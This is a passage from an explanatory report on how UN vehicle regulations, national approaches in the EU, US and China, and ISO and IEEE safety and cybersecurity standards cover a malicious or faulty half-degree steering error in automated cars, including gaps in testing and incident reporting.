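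Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July 2026 gave the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object, and the regulation will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do so. The Korea Herald reports that there are 62 parties, so 13 objections would stop it. This is unlikely, because more than half of the parties took part in the June vote and all of those that did voted in favour.

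The new rules take a different approach from the limits in the table. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the World Forum that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". Authorities would judge the evidence and could ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

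A manufacturer would therefore probably have to set its own limit on how far the car may stray after a steering error and defend that figure to the authority. This has some advantages, since a fixed limit of 0.9 m would suit the example car's lane but be too loose for a narrow street. But two manufacturers could assume different attackers and choose different tolerances, and an assessor might have no common figure to judge them against.

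Guidance on what evidence manufacturers should provide could make the assessments more uniform. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft of such guidance, due for discussion in September 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group also expects at least two rounds of amendments to the rules, so the requirements could become more specific.

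### The EU, the United States and China

The EU takes part in the 1958 agreement and applies UN regulations in its type approval. Regulations 155 and 171 appear in its Official Journal. An EU authority must therefore examine a car's steering functions and its manufacturer's cybersecurity measures before approving the car.

The United States belongs only to the 1998 agreement. It voted for the global technical regulation, but that vote does not change American law. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (January 2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, each country is expected to begin the process of adopting all or part of the text and must notify the World Forum if it decides it cannot. NHTSA asked the public whether the draft conflicts with existing federal safety standards and how it might affect innovation. American manufacturers certify their own cars, so no federal authority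 has to approve a car's response to altered steering before it goes on sale.

China also belongs only to the 1998 agreement, but its industry ministry is preparing mandatory standards for Level 3 and Level 4 systems with more detailed technical requirements than the global text, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that the drafting was complete by late June and the standard was awaiting approval. It includes standardised test scenarios, so China seems the most likely of the three to give assessors a fixed test. Neither report mentions a test with altered commands.

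### Which standard covers which cause?

Regulations specify what a manufacturer must demonstrate, and engineering standards describe how to do the work. Following the standards is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, but manufacturers commonly use them as evidence. Four standards are relevant here, each covering different causes of error.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the driver could control it. The rating determines how strict the development process must be. Engineers must also determine how long a fault can last before it becomes dangerous, which is similar to the time to hazard in the attack studies. This time is at most 0.96 s for a half-degree steering error on the example car.

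ISO 21448 covers cases in which nothing has broken but the system performs inadequately, such as when a camera network misclassifies a repaired crack in the road as a lane line. Under ISO/SAE 21434, which covers attacks, engineers identify what an attacker could damage, trace the possible ways in, and judge how feasible each one is.

IEEE 2846 is narrower and sets out the assumptions a safety model should use about other road users, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. RSS, the model that calculates safe gaps, needs such assumptions. The standard does not address errors in the car's own commands.

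The same half-degree error can fall under three of these standards.

| Cause of the steering error | Standard |
|---|---|
| A faulty chip in the steering unit | ISO 26262 |
| Worn lane markings that the network misreads | ISO 21448 |
| An altered message between controller and steering unit | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| A backdoor planted in the training data | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| A misleading pattern that someone puts on the road | ISO/SAE 21434, though the weakness is one that ISO 21448 addresses |

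The last case is the hardest to assign. The attacker never touches the car's electronics, and the neural network fails in the same way as it would with an accidental patch of tar. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, while security engineers may concentrate on in-vehicle networks and software. Unless a manufacturer explicitly assigns the case, the safety and security teams could each assume that the other is handling it.

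### Who must consider an altered steering command?

Suppose an attacker adds 0.5 degrees to the example car's steering command after the controller has computed it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) covers both the car and the manufacturer's system for managing cybersecurity. The manufacturer has to assess the risks, protect the car against them and keep watching for attacks after the sale. The threats it must consider include false messages on the car's internal network, such as this altered steering command. The manufacturer could guard against them by having the steering unit check that each message comes from the controller.

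A broken component could also turn the wheels by half a degree, so the functional safety engineers should have considered the same motion. Their work should produce a fallback and a time limit for detecting the error. With the response time and fallback assumed earlier, the alarm has to come within 0.25 s. A residual test on the steering can work for both component faults and injected errors.

The safety and security analyses depend on each other, and ISO 26262 asks the teams to exchange information. Otherwise, the safety team might assume that the network delivers every command unchanged, and the security team might give the attack a low rating because it wrongly expects the driver to correct the steering in time.

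Finally, the authority that approves the steering or driving system has to examine the manufacturer's safety concept. At Level 2, it considers whether the driver can control the effects of a steering or acceleration error. At Level 3, the system itself has to detect the error and respond. Under the new rules for driverless cars, the safety case should cover such errors.

None of the four UN regulations prescribes a standard test in which an assessor injects malicious steering commands and measures how far the car strays. Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to test its protections but does not specify which tests to use. A security engineer can accept a test that shows the steering unit rejecting a false message, even if no one measures what happens if a message gets through.

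UN regulations on electronic steering and braking systems have long allowed assessors to simulate a fault in one unit during approval tests by applying false output signals. A false steering signal would move the car exactly as an attack would. But the test represents a single failure, and the assessor has no reason to apply it at the worst moment in traffic, although timing made a large difference in the DriveFI experiments.

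Attacks on cars in use may also be hard to count. The draft guidance for driverless cars listed "ADS control channel manipulated" among the cybersecurity incidents that manufacturers should report. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to delete that entry and broaden another to cover any threat to a safety-relevant control unit. If the change is accepted, an altered steering command would no longer have its own entry, and manufacturers would have to decide whether it counts as a threat to a control unit.
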